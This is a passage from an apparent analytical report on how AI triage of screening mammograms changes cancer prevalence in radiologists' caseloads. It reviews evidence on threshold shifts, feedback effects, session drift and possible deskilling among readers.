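The AI mostly removes healthy women whose mammograms look plainly normal, but the table holds d′ at 2.5, as though it removed healthy women at random. The healthy women who remain have mammograms that look more suspicious on average than before, so the two curves move closer together and d′ falls, even though the radiologist is as skilled as ever. Measured d′ can also rise if the AI clears cancers that she would have missed, but the loss of easy negatives pulls it down.

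Suppose d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 because the average for healthy women has risen by half a standard deviation. At a prevalence of 1.52%, the formula gives a sensitivity of 73% and a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The sensitivity is the same as before routing, so a lesion has to look just as suspicious as it used to to prompt a recall. The higher prevalence alone would lower the ideal threshold, but removing the easy negatives raises it by the same amount.

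A radiologist's decision about a doubtful exam depends on what fraction of similar-looking exams are cancers. If the AI clears only exams that no radiologist would have hesitated over, that fraction stays the same, because the doubtful exams still include the same number of cancers and the same number of healthy women. The radiologist therefore has no reason to treat them differently, however much the prevalence of cancer in her caseload has risen.

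Real AI systems also clear some doubtful exams. In the enriched Norwegian sample, clearing exams with scores of 1 to 5 would remove 38.7% of the radiologists' false positives and a larger share of all exams. This suggests a rough correction, which is to multiply β for the old caseload by the share of past false positives that would still reach the expert. With 61.3% remaining, β falls from 4.8 to 2.9, and the ideal threshold on the original scale moves from 1.88 to 1.68. At that threshold the radiologist would find about 79% of the cancers, compared with 73% if she kept her old threshold and 83% if she adjusted for prevalence alone.

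The correction is crude because it assumes that all false alarms lie close to the threshold and ignores the few cancers that the AI clears. It is still a better guide than prevalence alone, and it needs only records that the operator already has. It also implies that telling a radiologist that cancer is now twice as common in her caseload, without telling her which exams the AI has removed, could push her threshold too low.

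### How far people actually move

People generally shift their thresholds in the right direction but not by the right amount. In *Suboptimal Decision Criteria Are Predicted by Subjectively Weighted Probabilities and Rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2014) asked people to detect a target that could appear in one of two places, and varied both the probability of each place and the reward for a correct answer. People would have earned the most money by strongly favouring one place, but they favoured it less than they should have. Other experiments on probability have found the same pattern.

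The miss rates from the baggage experiment give a rough idea of how far thresholds move. Converted to standard deviations of a bell curve, as in the calculation of d′, they show that people's thresholds moved by 0.48 when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, and by another 0.47 when it fell from 10% to 1%. The first fall in prevalence is more than four times as large as the second in percentage points, but the two are almost equal in the logarithm of the odds, which the formula uses, at 2.2 and 2.4. People thus seem to have responded to the ratio of targets to non-targets, moving their thresholds by about 0.2 standard deviations for each unit of log odds.

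At this rate, the threshold would move by about 0.17 standard deviations at the Norwegian cut-off, roughly half of the 0.32 in the formula. A radiologist who started at a sensitivity of 73% would reach about 78%, which is close to the 79% from the corrected threshold only by coincidence. The estimate extrapolates from three miss rates, measured in 12 people, to a range of prevalence that the data barely reach, and it treats early stopping as part of the threshold. It can still give an operator an order of magnitude. An increase of a few percentage points in sensitivity would be unsurprising, but an increase of 20 would need another explanation.

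### When people widen the category instead

In the results so far, people became stricter when targets were rare, but in 2018 Levari and colleagues reported the opposite. They showed people dots in colours between blue and purple and asked whether each dot was blue. As blue dots fell from 50% to 6% of the total, people began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that people widen a category as its clear examples become rarer.

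On the website where software deletes copies of banned material, rule-breaking posts become rarer among those left for the moderators. The classic prevalence effect predicts that the moderators will let more violations through, whereas concept change predicts that they will start deleting milder posts they would once have allowed. The operator needs to know which to expect in order to decide whether to encourage moderators to be stricter or more lenient.

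*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the direction in which the threshold moves depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. The study tested 60 people online with the blue and purple dots and analysed the results of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then, without warning, only 10% of the next 400 were. Once blue had become rare, people called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they were not. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave a similar result. Discriminability changed little, with some small falls, such as from 2.59 to 2.33 in one comparison.

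Lyu and colleagues explain the reversal by what people can keep track of. Without feedback, a person knows only how often she has said "blue". When blue dots become rare, she notices she is saying it less, suspects she has become too strict, and starts to accept more doubtful dots as blue. With feedback, she also learns about her errors. When few dots are blue, most of her errors are purple dots she called blue, so she becomes stricter. The two kinds of information push her threshold in opposite directions, and explicit feedback about errors affects her more than a vague sense of how often she has said "blue".

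In their experiments, people given feedback at low prevalence answered faster and sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue. This looks a lot like early stopping, and a stricter threshold for doubtful dots would not explain the misses. Lyu and colleagues doubt that slips of the finger explain most of them, and suggest that some may have occurred because people traded accuracy for speed.

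Searching a mammogram is very different from judging one dot at a time. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the comparison to visual search. People looked for a letter T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at low prevalence and gave up sooner on empty displays. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. This is a conference abstract about a simple letter search, but it suggests that concept change can also occur in search.

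More realistic tasks have given a weaker version of this result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people looked for hazards in road scenes, picked out cancerous blood cells or compared unfamiliar faces. In each, people who received feedback became stricter at low prevalence. Without feedback this effect disappeared, but people did not reliably start to accept more doubtful cases. The safest reading is that feedback makes people stricter when targets are rare, and that without it their thresholds may stay the same or become more lenient.

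### The pooled evidence

Caruso and colleagues also carried out the largest meta-analysis of these search experiments so far. They compared people's thresholds and discriminability when targets were rare (1–30% of trials) and when they were more common (40–60%). They pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications, using a method that allows for results from the same study being related, and expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

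| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shift to a stricter threshold when targets are rare | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 |
| Difference in d′ | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra threshold shift with feedback after every trial | 0.97 | 0.08 to 1.86 |
| Extra threshold shift per percentage point of difference in prevalence | 0.054 | 0.013 to 0.096 |

The threshold shift is very large by the standards of psychology, while the difference in d′ is small enough that it could be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a threshold shift between 0.10 and 3.50, so the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. Results did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or by kind of image or time limit.

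The result on feedback deserves more caution. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions to test what changed the size of the effects, and two were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. The feedback result is unlikely to be only a fluke, because feedback was their main hypothesis and the result agrees with experiments that varied feedback directly. But studies with and without feedback also differ in other ways, and the confidence interval runs from almost no extra shift to an extra shift larger than the average effect.

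Feedback given as a summary after a block of trials made no detectable difference. This would matter in practice because professionals are far more likely to receive a periodic summary than a verdict on each case. But all six estimates came from a single publication, so the question remains open.

Missing and unpublished results could also have inflated the main estimate. About 140 comparisons met the criteria, but Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that small studies with weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation, and they argue that no plausible number of missing results would reverse the effect. Even if both points are right, an operator should still expect real shifts to be smaller than the average of 1.80 suggests.

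The biggest limitation of this evidence for routing is the range of prevalence studied. Every comparison was between a rare target and one that appeared about half the time, and most of the rare targets appeared on 2–5% of trials. Few studies went below 1%, where screening programmes start before routing. Caruso and colleagues describe the relation between the difference in prevalence and the threshold shift as approximately linear. If that held at these low rates, routing would barely move the threshold, because a rise from 0.69% to 1.52%, less than one percentage point, would add only about 0.04 to the shift.

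But the same rise more than doubles the odds of cancer, and on the formula's logarithmic scale it is about a fifth of the change from 2% to 50%. The original baggage experiment supports the logarithmic scale, since misses rose more between 10% and 1% prevalence than between 50% and 10%. A straight line fitted to differences of 25 to 48 percentage points cannot show what happens within a single point near zero. Until someone tests that range directly, the logarithmic prediction is safer for planning, because it gives operators a shift to look for.

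### Experts who learn the answer late or never

Most laboratory participants who received feedback learned immediately whether each answer was right. A radiologist learns this much later for some of her answers and never learns it for others. Further tests show whether a woman she recalls has cancer, but a cancer she misses may be found only between screenings, as an interval cancer, or at the next screening. She therefore learns about her false alarms sooner and more completely than about her misses. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody had yet repeated their experiments with delayed or incomplete feedback, so any prediction about how her threshold will move is an inference.

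If she knows that cancer has become more common among her cases, she should lower her threshold. Caruso and colleagues think that feedback works largely by shaping the prevalence people expect, which suggests that telling her the new figure could have some of the same effect. If she doesn't know the figure and seldom learns her results, her threshold may fall slowly or not at all.

The radiologist could even become stricter about which women she recalls. Routing raises the share of women on her list whom she recalls, even if she judges every exam as before. If she notices the rise, she may conclude that she has become too cautious and begin to clear exams she would once have recalled. Lyu and colleagues propose the same mechanism, in the opposite direction, for concept change. Their experiments tested only falling prevalence, so this prediction is less secure than the classic effect, but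 the shift would do more damage. She would miss more of the cancers she used to find, while a larger share of her exams contained one.

Feedback on false alarms could move the radiologist's threshold in either direction, depending partly on which statistic she sees. She now makes more false alarms per exam she reads, but a larger share of her recalls turn out to be cancer, because the AI has removed some of the healthy women she would have recalled and very few women with cancer. Her reading will therefore look worse if a report gives false alarms per exam and better if it gives cancers per recall, even though she reads exams the same way as before.

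An operator can tell these outcomes apart by comparing a reader's sensitivity and specificity with the values expected if the reader had not changed. A lower threshold would make sensitivity higher than expected and specificity lower, and a higher threshold would do the reverse. If both are lower than expected, a threshold shift alone cannot be the cause, and early stopping or lost skill becomes more likely.

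### One reader with two lists

Many experts will read caseloads with and without AI routing in the same week. In the morning, a radiologist might read the exams left after AI routing in one programme, and in the afternoon, every exam from a programme that doesn't use AI. If the two caseloads differed only in prevalence, her ideal threshold, with the costs and d′ used above, would be 1.56 in the morning and 1.88 in the afternoon.

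If she used the morning threshold in the afternoon, she would raise about 29 more false alarms and find about 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 unrouted exams. That is 45 false alarms for each extra cancer found, well above the justifiable maximum of 30. If she used the afternoon threshold in the morning, she would avoid about 29 false alarms but miss about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 routed exams. That is only 20 false alarms avoided for each extra cancer missed, fewer than the 30 needed to justify it.

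Experiments suggest that people find it hard to keep such lists apart. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, had people carry out two searches side by side, with different prevalence in each. People often failed to hold separate thresholds when the items in the two searches looked alike, but managed it when the items looked different. A fuller paper in Korean, by Park, Son and Hyun, likewise describes the threshold from one search transferring to a similar one. Routed and unrouted mammograms look alike, and the radiologist can't tell from the image which list it came from, so she is in the situation where people had the most trouble.

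Thresholds also carry over from one period of work to the next. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, people who had just judged rare targets with feedback stayed strict when the feedback stopped, even though targets were common again at first. In the experiment with shapes, this prevented concept change altogether. A radiologist who moves from an unrouted list, where cancer is rarest, to a routed one may also start with too strict a threshold and adjust only as cases accumulate. The experiments do not show how many mammograms that would take, but with one or two cancers in every hundred exams, she would have little to learn from in a single morning.

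Carry-over also makes the effect of routing harder to measure. An operator might compare the same radiologists' results on routed and unrouted lists, assuming that they read the unrouted list as they did before the scheme began. If the routed list has shifted their threshold on both, the comparison will show little difference, and the operator will wrongly conclude that the threshold has not moved. Records from before the scheme, or from radiologists who read only unrouted exams, make a better baseline.

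## What happens to professionals when prevalence changes

The best-controlled test would have the same radiologists read the same mammograms twice, changing only how common cancer was in the rest of the list. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) explain in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* why nobody has run this test. Radiologists would notice at once if researchers added enough cancers to their daily work to make the disease common, and a laboratory session with a realistic prevalence would need thousands of normal exams. Researchers have instead usually compared everyday reading with a special session with many cancers.

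### A list that is half cancers

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) comes closest to the situation of a radiologist whose easy exams have gone to AI. The researchers used screening mammograms taken between 2010 and 2013 at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. They randomly picked 379 women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. Hospital records showed what the original screening radiologists had decided about each woman.

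Three other breast radiologists then read all 758 exams, without knowing how many contained cancer. Two of them shared the first reading and the third did the second. If either reader flagged an exam, two of the three discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman, as in ordinary Swedish screening. (They later reread the exams with AI advice, which tests assistance and not routing.)

| | Original screening | Reader study |
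|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged by either reader | 241 (64%) | 318 (84%) |
| Healthy women flagged by either reader | 17 (4%) | 126 (33%) |
| Women with cancer recalled after discussion | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) |
| Healthy women recalled after discussion | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) |

Sensitivity rose from 61% to 81%, while specificity fell from 98% to 67%. The images were the same, so a different mix of cases does not explain the change. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the list and unconsciously became more willing to recall patients. When AI sorts exams by risk, they expect the same shift among radiologists who read the high-risk list and the opposite shift among those who read the low-risk list.

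The change is in the same direction as in laboratory experiments on prevalence, but a shifted threshold alone doesn't explain its size. The original figures give a d′ (a measure of how well readers tell cancers from healthy breasts) of about 2.4, and the reader study gives about 1.3. If d′ had stayed at 2.4, raising sensitivity to 81% would have lowered specificity only to about 94%, and the study radiologists would have recalled 23 healthy women instead of 124. The threshold shift therefore accounts for about 17 of the 118 extra false alarms, and the rest came from the lower d′.

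This calculation assumes that the evidence from cancers varies as much as the evidence from healthy breasts. Cancers probably vary more, since some are obvious and others invisible. But a threshold shift could explain both pairs of figures only if the evidence from cancers varied nearly three times as widely, which seems unlikely.

A more likely reason is that the study radiologists had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or other patient information, whereas the original radiologists knew about past biopsies and any symptoms the woman had mentioned. An earlier mammogram can show that a suspicious patch has looked the same for years, and a radiologist without one may recall the woman as a precaution.

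The discussions followed the same pattern. They cleared 11 of the 17 healthy women whom a reader had flagged in the original screening, but only 2 of 126 in the reader study. In the study, the two colleagues had no information beyond the image itself, so they had little basis for overruling a flag. They also had little reason to, because their decision would not send a real woman for needless tests. Their sense that cancer was common in the list may also have made them less willing to overrule flags, but we cannot tell from these figures by how much.

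The readers were also different people. Radiologists differ in how readily they recall patients, and with only three in the study, one lenient reader could have shifted the totals. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a 50% share of cancers is extremely high even for a high-risk list. Comparing each radiologist's earlier and later exams would have tested their idea that awareness grew gradually, but they report only totals.

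Routing would change prevalence far less than the reader study did. If cancer was about as common in the original screening as in Norway, the study increased the odds of cancer 144-fold. Clearing the Norwegian exams with scores of 1 to 5 would increase the odds 2.2-fold. If radiologists nevertheless changed as much on that routed list as they did in the reader study, they would find about 3 more cancers and raise about 300 more false alarms per 1,000 exams. These figures should not be used for planning, and the study should not be used to forecast how recall will change under routing.

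### Test cases hidden in routine work

Evans and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing one group of radiologists in both settings with the same information. They took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them invented names and slipped them into the daily screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The share of cancers in that work rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each test case went to one radiologist, who learned it was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

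The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the special session. False alarms went from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 15 cancers missed in routine work were visible to radiologists in this practice, since in the special session all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight.

Earlier mammograms accompanied 46 of the 100 cases in both settings, so missing information cannot explain the difference, though it might in the Swedish study. Measured d′ rose from about 1.4 in routine work to 1.8 in the special session, but this increase is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers. Radiologists may also have stopped searching sooner in routine work, which would explain some of the difference.

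The special session differed from routine work in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should, if anything, have made them less careful, and so cannot explain why they found more cancers. Other research partly supports this argument. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms that they had already judged in the clinic, and on average they had done better in the clinic. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) describes a comparison of 27 radiologists in which sensitivity and specificity were both higher in routine practice than on a test set where a quarter of the exams showed cancer.

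Al-Bazzaz and Evans both found higher sensitivity in the special session. A general loss of performance in the laboratory would have lowered sensitivity, so it can't alone explain the fall in specificity in Sweden. Prevalence is a good candidate, but not the only one, because false alarms do less harm in a study. A radiologist who knows that a recall will frighten nobody should lower her threshold at any prevalence, and she would then find more cancers and raise more false alarms. Neither study can separate this effect from a response to prevalence.

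### Studies that found little or nothing

Boone and colleagues screened more than 11,000 abstracts for research on how the setting of a study affects readers of medical images, and found only three papers that varied prevalence. In one, from 1996, six radiologists looked for blood clots in the lung arteries. Their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share of positive cases increased from 20% to 60%. The other two papers, both from one group, suggest the opposite.

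That group had 14 readers look for lung nodules and other abnormalities in chest X-rays at five levels of prevalence, from 2% to 28%. Neither sensitivity nor the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate positives from negatives across all possible thresholds, rose significantly with prevalence. The sensitivity result is evidence against a threshold shift, but the area result is not, because moving a threshold leaves the area unchanged.

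Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, then reanalysed the same data to see whether the readers had changed how confidently they reported an abnormality. Unexpectedly, average confidence that a nodule was present rose as nodules became rarer. When prevalence fell from 21% to 2%, confidence ratings rose from 15 to 20 for X-rays without a nodule and from 53 to 58 for those with one. The pattern was similar for the other two abnormalities, and the overall trend was statistically significant.

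Evans and colleagues correctly cite this as consistent with a threshold shift, but it is the reverse of the shift they found. It resembles the concept change that people show without feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* supports the idea that feedback affects professionals too. In that study, experts and novices looked for blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell, and both groups adjusted their thresholds to prevalence only when they received feedback.

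The chest X-ray result deserves particular weight because the lowest prevalence tested, 2%, is close to what routing leaves in a screening programme. Evans and colleagues compared about 1% with 50%, and their result may reflect the upper part of that range more than the lower. An operator should therefore treat a lower threshold after routing as the likelier outcome, but not a certain one.

### Radiologists who are only told the prevalence

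Radiologists could easily be told how common cancer is in their remaining caseload, so it matters whether that information alone changes how they read scans. Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, showed 13 trainee radiologists ten short videos, made from CT scans, that moved through the inside of a colon. Half of the videos contained a polyp. The trainees watched the same ten videos three times in varying order, but believed they were seeing three different sets, from populations with a prevalence of 20%, 50% and 80%.

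Most measures barely changed. The trainees took about half a second to look at a polyp, whatever prevalence they had been told to expect. They correctly reported 71% of the polyps when they expected a prevalence of 20%, 86% at 50% and 75% at 80%. The difference between 20% and 50% was statistically significant, but the rate fell again at 80%, which would not happen if expectation had a steady effect. Only five videos contained polyps, and nearly everyone found the polyps in three of them, so the result depends largely on the other two. The trainees also had little experience with this kind of scan, and they could not pause the videos to search longer when they expected more polyps.

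Experienced radiologists who could take their time searched longer when they expected more abnormal images. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, to 22 radiologists and told different groups to expect different numbers of abnormal images. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* combines the timings from this study and a similar one by Reed's group. The radiologists spent 8–10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormal ones, and 17–18 seconds when they expected the most. The images were the same, so the expectation alone roughly doubled their search time.

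Longer searches don't necessarily bring better answers. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, 33 radiologists looked for signs of cancer in the same 47 chest X-rays, with clinical histories that changed how likely they thought cancer was. Higher expectations led them to report cancer too often. Telling radiologists that cancer is now twice as common could therefore lengthen reading times and increase false alarms, and the staffing plan should allow for both.

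A lesion's seriousness can also matter more than its frequency. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues asked 10 radiologists and a group of novices to look for three kinds of lesion in medical images. The most common was a bulla, an air pocket in the lung that is seldom urgent, which appeared in 40% of trials. The rarest was cancer, which appeared in 2%. The radiologists missed a larger share of the bullae than of the other lesions, contrary to the usual prevalence effect, while the novices missed all three kinds about equally. Radiologists seem to have learned to look hardest for the lesions that would do most harm if they missed them, which may partly protect cancers from the effects of low prevalence.

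### Experts and novices who moved in opposite directions

*Hip fracture or not* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors who diagnose hip fractures in their daily work with other doctors and medical students. Participants judged a set of 50 X-rays online, with no time limit. One set had 40 X-rays showing a fracture, and the other had 10. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who was right less than 60% of the time, and counted anyone who completed both sets as two people.

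| | Fractures in 80% of X-rays | Fractures in 20% of X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' threshold | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Novices' threshold | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Experts' misses | 20% | 24% |
| Novices' misses | 28% | 25% |
| Experts' d′ | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Novices' d′ | 1.29 | 1.32 |

When fractures were rare, the experts became slightly more reluctant to report them (a higher threshold) and the novices slightly less reluctant. Neither shift was statistically significant by itself, and the evidence that the groups differed is marginal (p = 0.04). The two sets also contained mostly different X-rays, so one may have been harder than the other.

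Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices had learned in training to worry more about missing a fracture than about raising a false alarm, or that they did not update their beliefs about how common fractures were. The novices' shift also resembles concept change, which would fit a task without feedback. If novices and experts really do differ, a trainee and a senior radiologist might respond to the same routed list in opposite ways, and averaging their results could hide both changes.

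The more useful result is that the experts' threshold moved by only 0.12 standard deviations, even though the odds of a fracture were 16 times higher in one set than in the other.

The table compares these studies of professionals by threshold shift per unit of log odds, estimated with the rough method used for the baggage experiment. The last column applies each study's rate to the Norwegian cut-off at a score of 5, for a radiologist who starts with a sensitivity of 73%.

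| Study | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Shift per unit of log odds | Sensitivity after routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung arteries, described by Boone and colleagues | 20% to 60% | 60% to 75% | 0.24 | 79% |
| Evans and colleagues | 1% to 50% | 70% to 88% | 0.14 | 77% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | about 0.7% to 50% | 61% to 81% | 0.12 | 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues, experts | 20% to 80% | 76% to 80% | 0.05 | 74% |

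The starting prevalence for Al-Bazzaz and colleagues is an assumption taken from Norway. The estimates also have every weakness of the studies they are based on, including laboratory effects, and the chest X-ray study would add a row with no increase. Still, the estimates are of the same order of magnitude, a rise in sensitivity of one to six percentage points, and the estimate from the baggage experiment falls within that range.

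### Drift within a reading session

A radiologist's detection performance may also change between the start and end of a list of cases. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for this in data from six reader studies, combined into five sets. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant changes.

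| Images read in one session | Share abnormal | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chest X-rays | 50% | −8* | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | 50% | −41* | +3 |
| 60 bone X-rays | 50% | −1 | +27* |
| 50 mammograms | 76% | −7 | +7 |
| 27 mammograms | 41% | +15* | +8* |

In the three longest sessions, readers became more reluctant to report an abnormality or worse at finding it. The very large fall for CT scans may be partly due to the set-up, which scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed. Readers did not change in this way in the short mammography sessions, and in the shortest one they improved on both measures. Readers also sped up by 9% to 23% in all four sets with timings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues chose studies for which they had the raw data and tested many possible effects, so any single figure in the table may be misleading.

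The pattern nevertheless fits poorly with Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' explanation. If radiologists used to low prevalence gradually notice that a list contains many abnormal cases, they should become more willing to report abnormalities as they read. In the long sessions, they instead became less willing or less accurate. They may have adjusted within the first few cases, or even before starting, since radiologists expect a reader study to contain many abnormal images. In either case, the threshold a radiologist starts with seems to matter at least as much as what she learns from the list.

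Real screening provides much better data. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women, read by 360 experts in England. The experts recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% by the 40th woman, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. Their time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. They raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity did not fall detectably.

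The women whose exams were read at the start and end of a session were probably alike. In half of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled a smaller share of women as the session went on. The pattern also held when Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared only sessions of similar length. They attribute the fall to a rising threshold for recall and shorter searches, both of which low prevalence also produces in the laboratory. Prevalence did not change during a session, but the experts saw one normal exam after another.

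Norwegian radiologists missed more cancers than English ones as they drifted towards a stricter threshold. In a study of 610,104 women that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 exams and detected cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or one cancer lost for every 50 false alarms avoided. Unlike the English data, the Norwegian data could not rule out that radiologists put difficult cases in a particular place in the list. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English experts start with such a low threshold for recall that becoming stricter mostly means recalling fewer women with minimal signs of cancer. If so, lowering the threshold further on a routed list in England would bring many extra recalls and few extra cancers, while the same change in Norway would find more extra cancers.

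Session length also complicates measuring the effect of routing. Suppose an English expert used to read 200 exams without a break and reads only 100 after the AI takes the rest. She now reads only in the early part of the session, when experts recall more women. A rough average of the English figures gives a recall rate of 4.0% over the first 100 exams and 3.75% over all 200. Shorter sessions alone would therefore raise her recall rate by about a fifteenth, even if the AI removed exams at random and she did not respond to prevalence.

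Other changes in how people organise their work can change recall rates further. Boone and colleagues report that when an American practice began reading mammograms in large uninterrupted batches, its recall rate fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, with no significant change in the cancers found. If a hospital introduces routing and rearranges its reading sessions in the same month, it will not know which change affected its recall rate.

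### Programmes in which software shares out the reading

Researchers in a laboratory can give all readers the same images, but in a working programme, software changes who reads which images. Radiologists' results then reflect both that selection and their own judgement. In the MASAI trial, for example, software helped to decide how many radiologists read each exam. A second reader finds some cancers that the first missed and adds some false alarms, so removing the second reader changes the programme's recall rate even if no radiologist's threshold moves. Comparing the trial's two groups therefore cannot isolate a change in individual radiologists' thresholds.

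The shorter reading times for exams that the AI tagged as normal in the German programme are also hard to interpret. The tag may have led radiologists to expect no cancer and stop searching sooner, just as radiologists in the chest X-ray studies searched less when they expected few abnormalities. But the tagged exams were also easier, and easy exams take less time even without a tag. Hiding the tag on some low-scoring exams would separate the two explanations.

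Recall rates and predictive values are not enough to settle the question by themselves. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer. Suppose radiologists used to read the exams of 10,000 women and recall 300, of whom 50 had cancer, for a predictive value of 17%. Software now clears 5,000 of the women, none of them among those 50. The radiologists recall 330 of the other 5,000, and 55 have cancer. The predictive value is still 17%, even though the radiologists recall 30 more women and find 5 more cancers than before.

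The published figures don't show whether the radiologists have changed, because that depends on which women the software cleared. If it cleared 100 of the 250 women who used to have false alarms, unchanged radiologists would have recalled 200 women, a quarter of them with cancer. Compared with that, the radiologists found 5 more cancers and raised 125 more false alarms, so their threshold has clearly dropped. If the software cleared only women whom nobody would have recalled, unchanged radiologists would have recalled 300. Compared with that, the radiologists found 5 more cancers and raised only 25 more false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance.

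Software also affects which images people examine in Danish mammography screening, Scotland's automated grading of diabetic eye images and automated reading of cervical smears. In these programmes too, a recall rate or predictive value cannot show whether readers' thresholds moved or the case mix changed, unless past decisions are broken down by the software's score. If readers know how the software selected their cases, their expectations can shift their thresholds at once. Otherwise, any shift has to come from the cases and results they see, and will probably be slower.

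## Judging whether experts lose skill on routine cases

Lost skill is harder to reverse than a shift in decision threshold, which can happen within a single reading session and can also be undone. Once routine cases are routed to AI, there is no record of how a radiologist would now read them, so the evidence has to come from other settings, nearly all of which differ from routing in some important way.

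### Why routing might erode skill

The most obvious reason experts might lose skill on routine cases is lack of practice. Suppose ten radiologists share 100,000 exams a year, and the AI takes 55% of them, the share that scored 1 to 5 in the Norwegian data. If all ten stay, each goes from reading 10,000 exams a year to 4,500, which is below the 5,000 that England's screening programme expects of its readers. If only five stay, each reads 9,000, but hardly any of these are plainly normal. Routing can therefore reduce a radiologist's practice on every kind of case or only on routine ones, depending on staffing.

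A radiologist also learns what normal looks like from routine cases. She can dismiss an odd patch partly because she has seen hundreds like it in healthy women. Once the AI clears the plainly normal exams, she sees only the healthy breasts that look suspicious. If she then has to read every exam again, she might see ordinary variation as abnormal. Or she might clear too many exams because she has grown used to suspicious-looking breasts being healthy. Both are guesses, and they would call for opposite corrections.

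Beginners have no skill to lose yet, but they usually learn from clear examples before doubtful ones. Sending easy cases to AI removes the clear examples from the daily work they train on.

### Why the loss might be small

A clearly normal mammogram probably teaches an experienced radiologist very little. A doubtful one makes her compare both breasts, check earlier images and weigh several explanations, and she may later learn whether she was right. Hard cases also exercise some of the same skills as easy ones, since most of the tissue in a suspicious mammogram is healthy. On this view, a caseload of hard cases could maintain or even improve her skill.

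Skills practised far beyond competence may also last for years, as swimming and cycling do. A radiologist who has read 200,000 mammograms might lose little by reading fewer.

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about a Polish study of the same name. They use the term for doctors practising less at what a reliable tool does for them and turning their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading. Those are all the situations in which a fallback matters, so the argument supports letting a skill lapse only where an operator can do without a fallback.

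There is some evidence from call centres that workers can keep their skills when AI is unavailable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study of workers whose AI assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, they still handled chats faster than before they had the assistant. But they could have learned from the suggestions it made on their own chats. Experts whose easy cases are sent to AI never see how it settles them, so they can't learn from it in this way.

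### A fall in detection in Poland

The best-known study of skill loss is about colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel to look for growths. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, so hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can mark anything in the video that looks like a growth.

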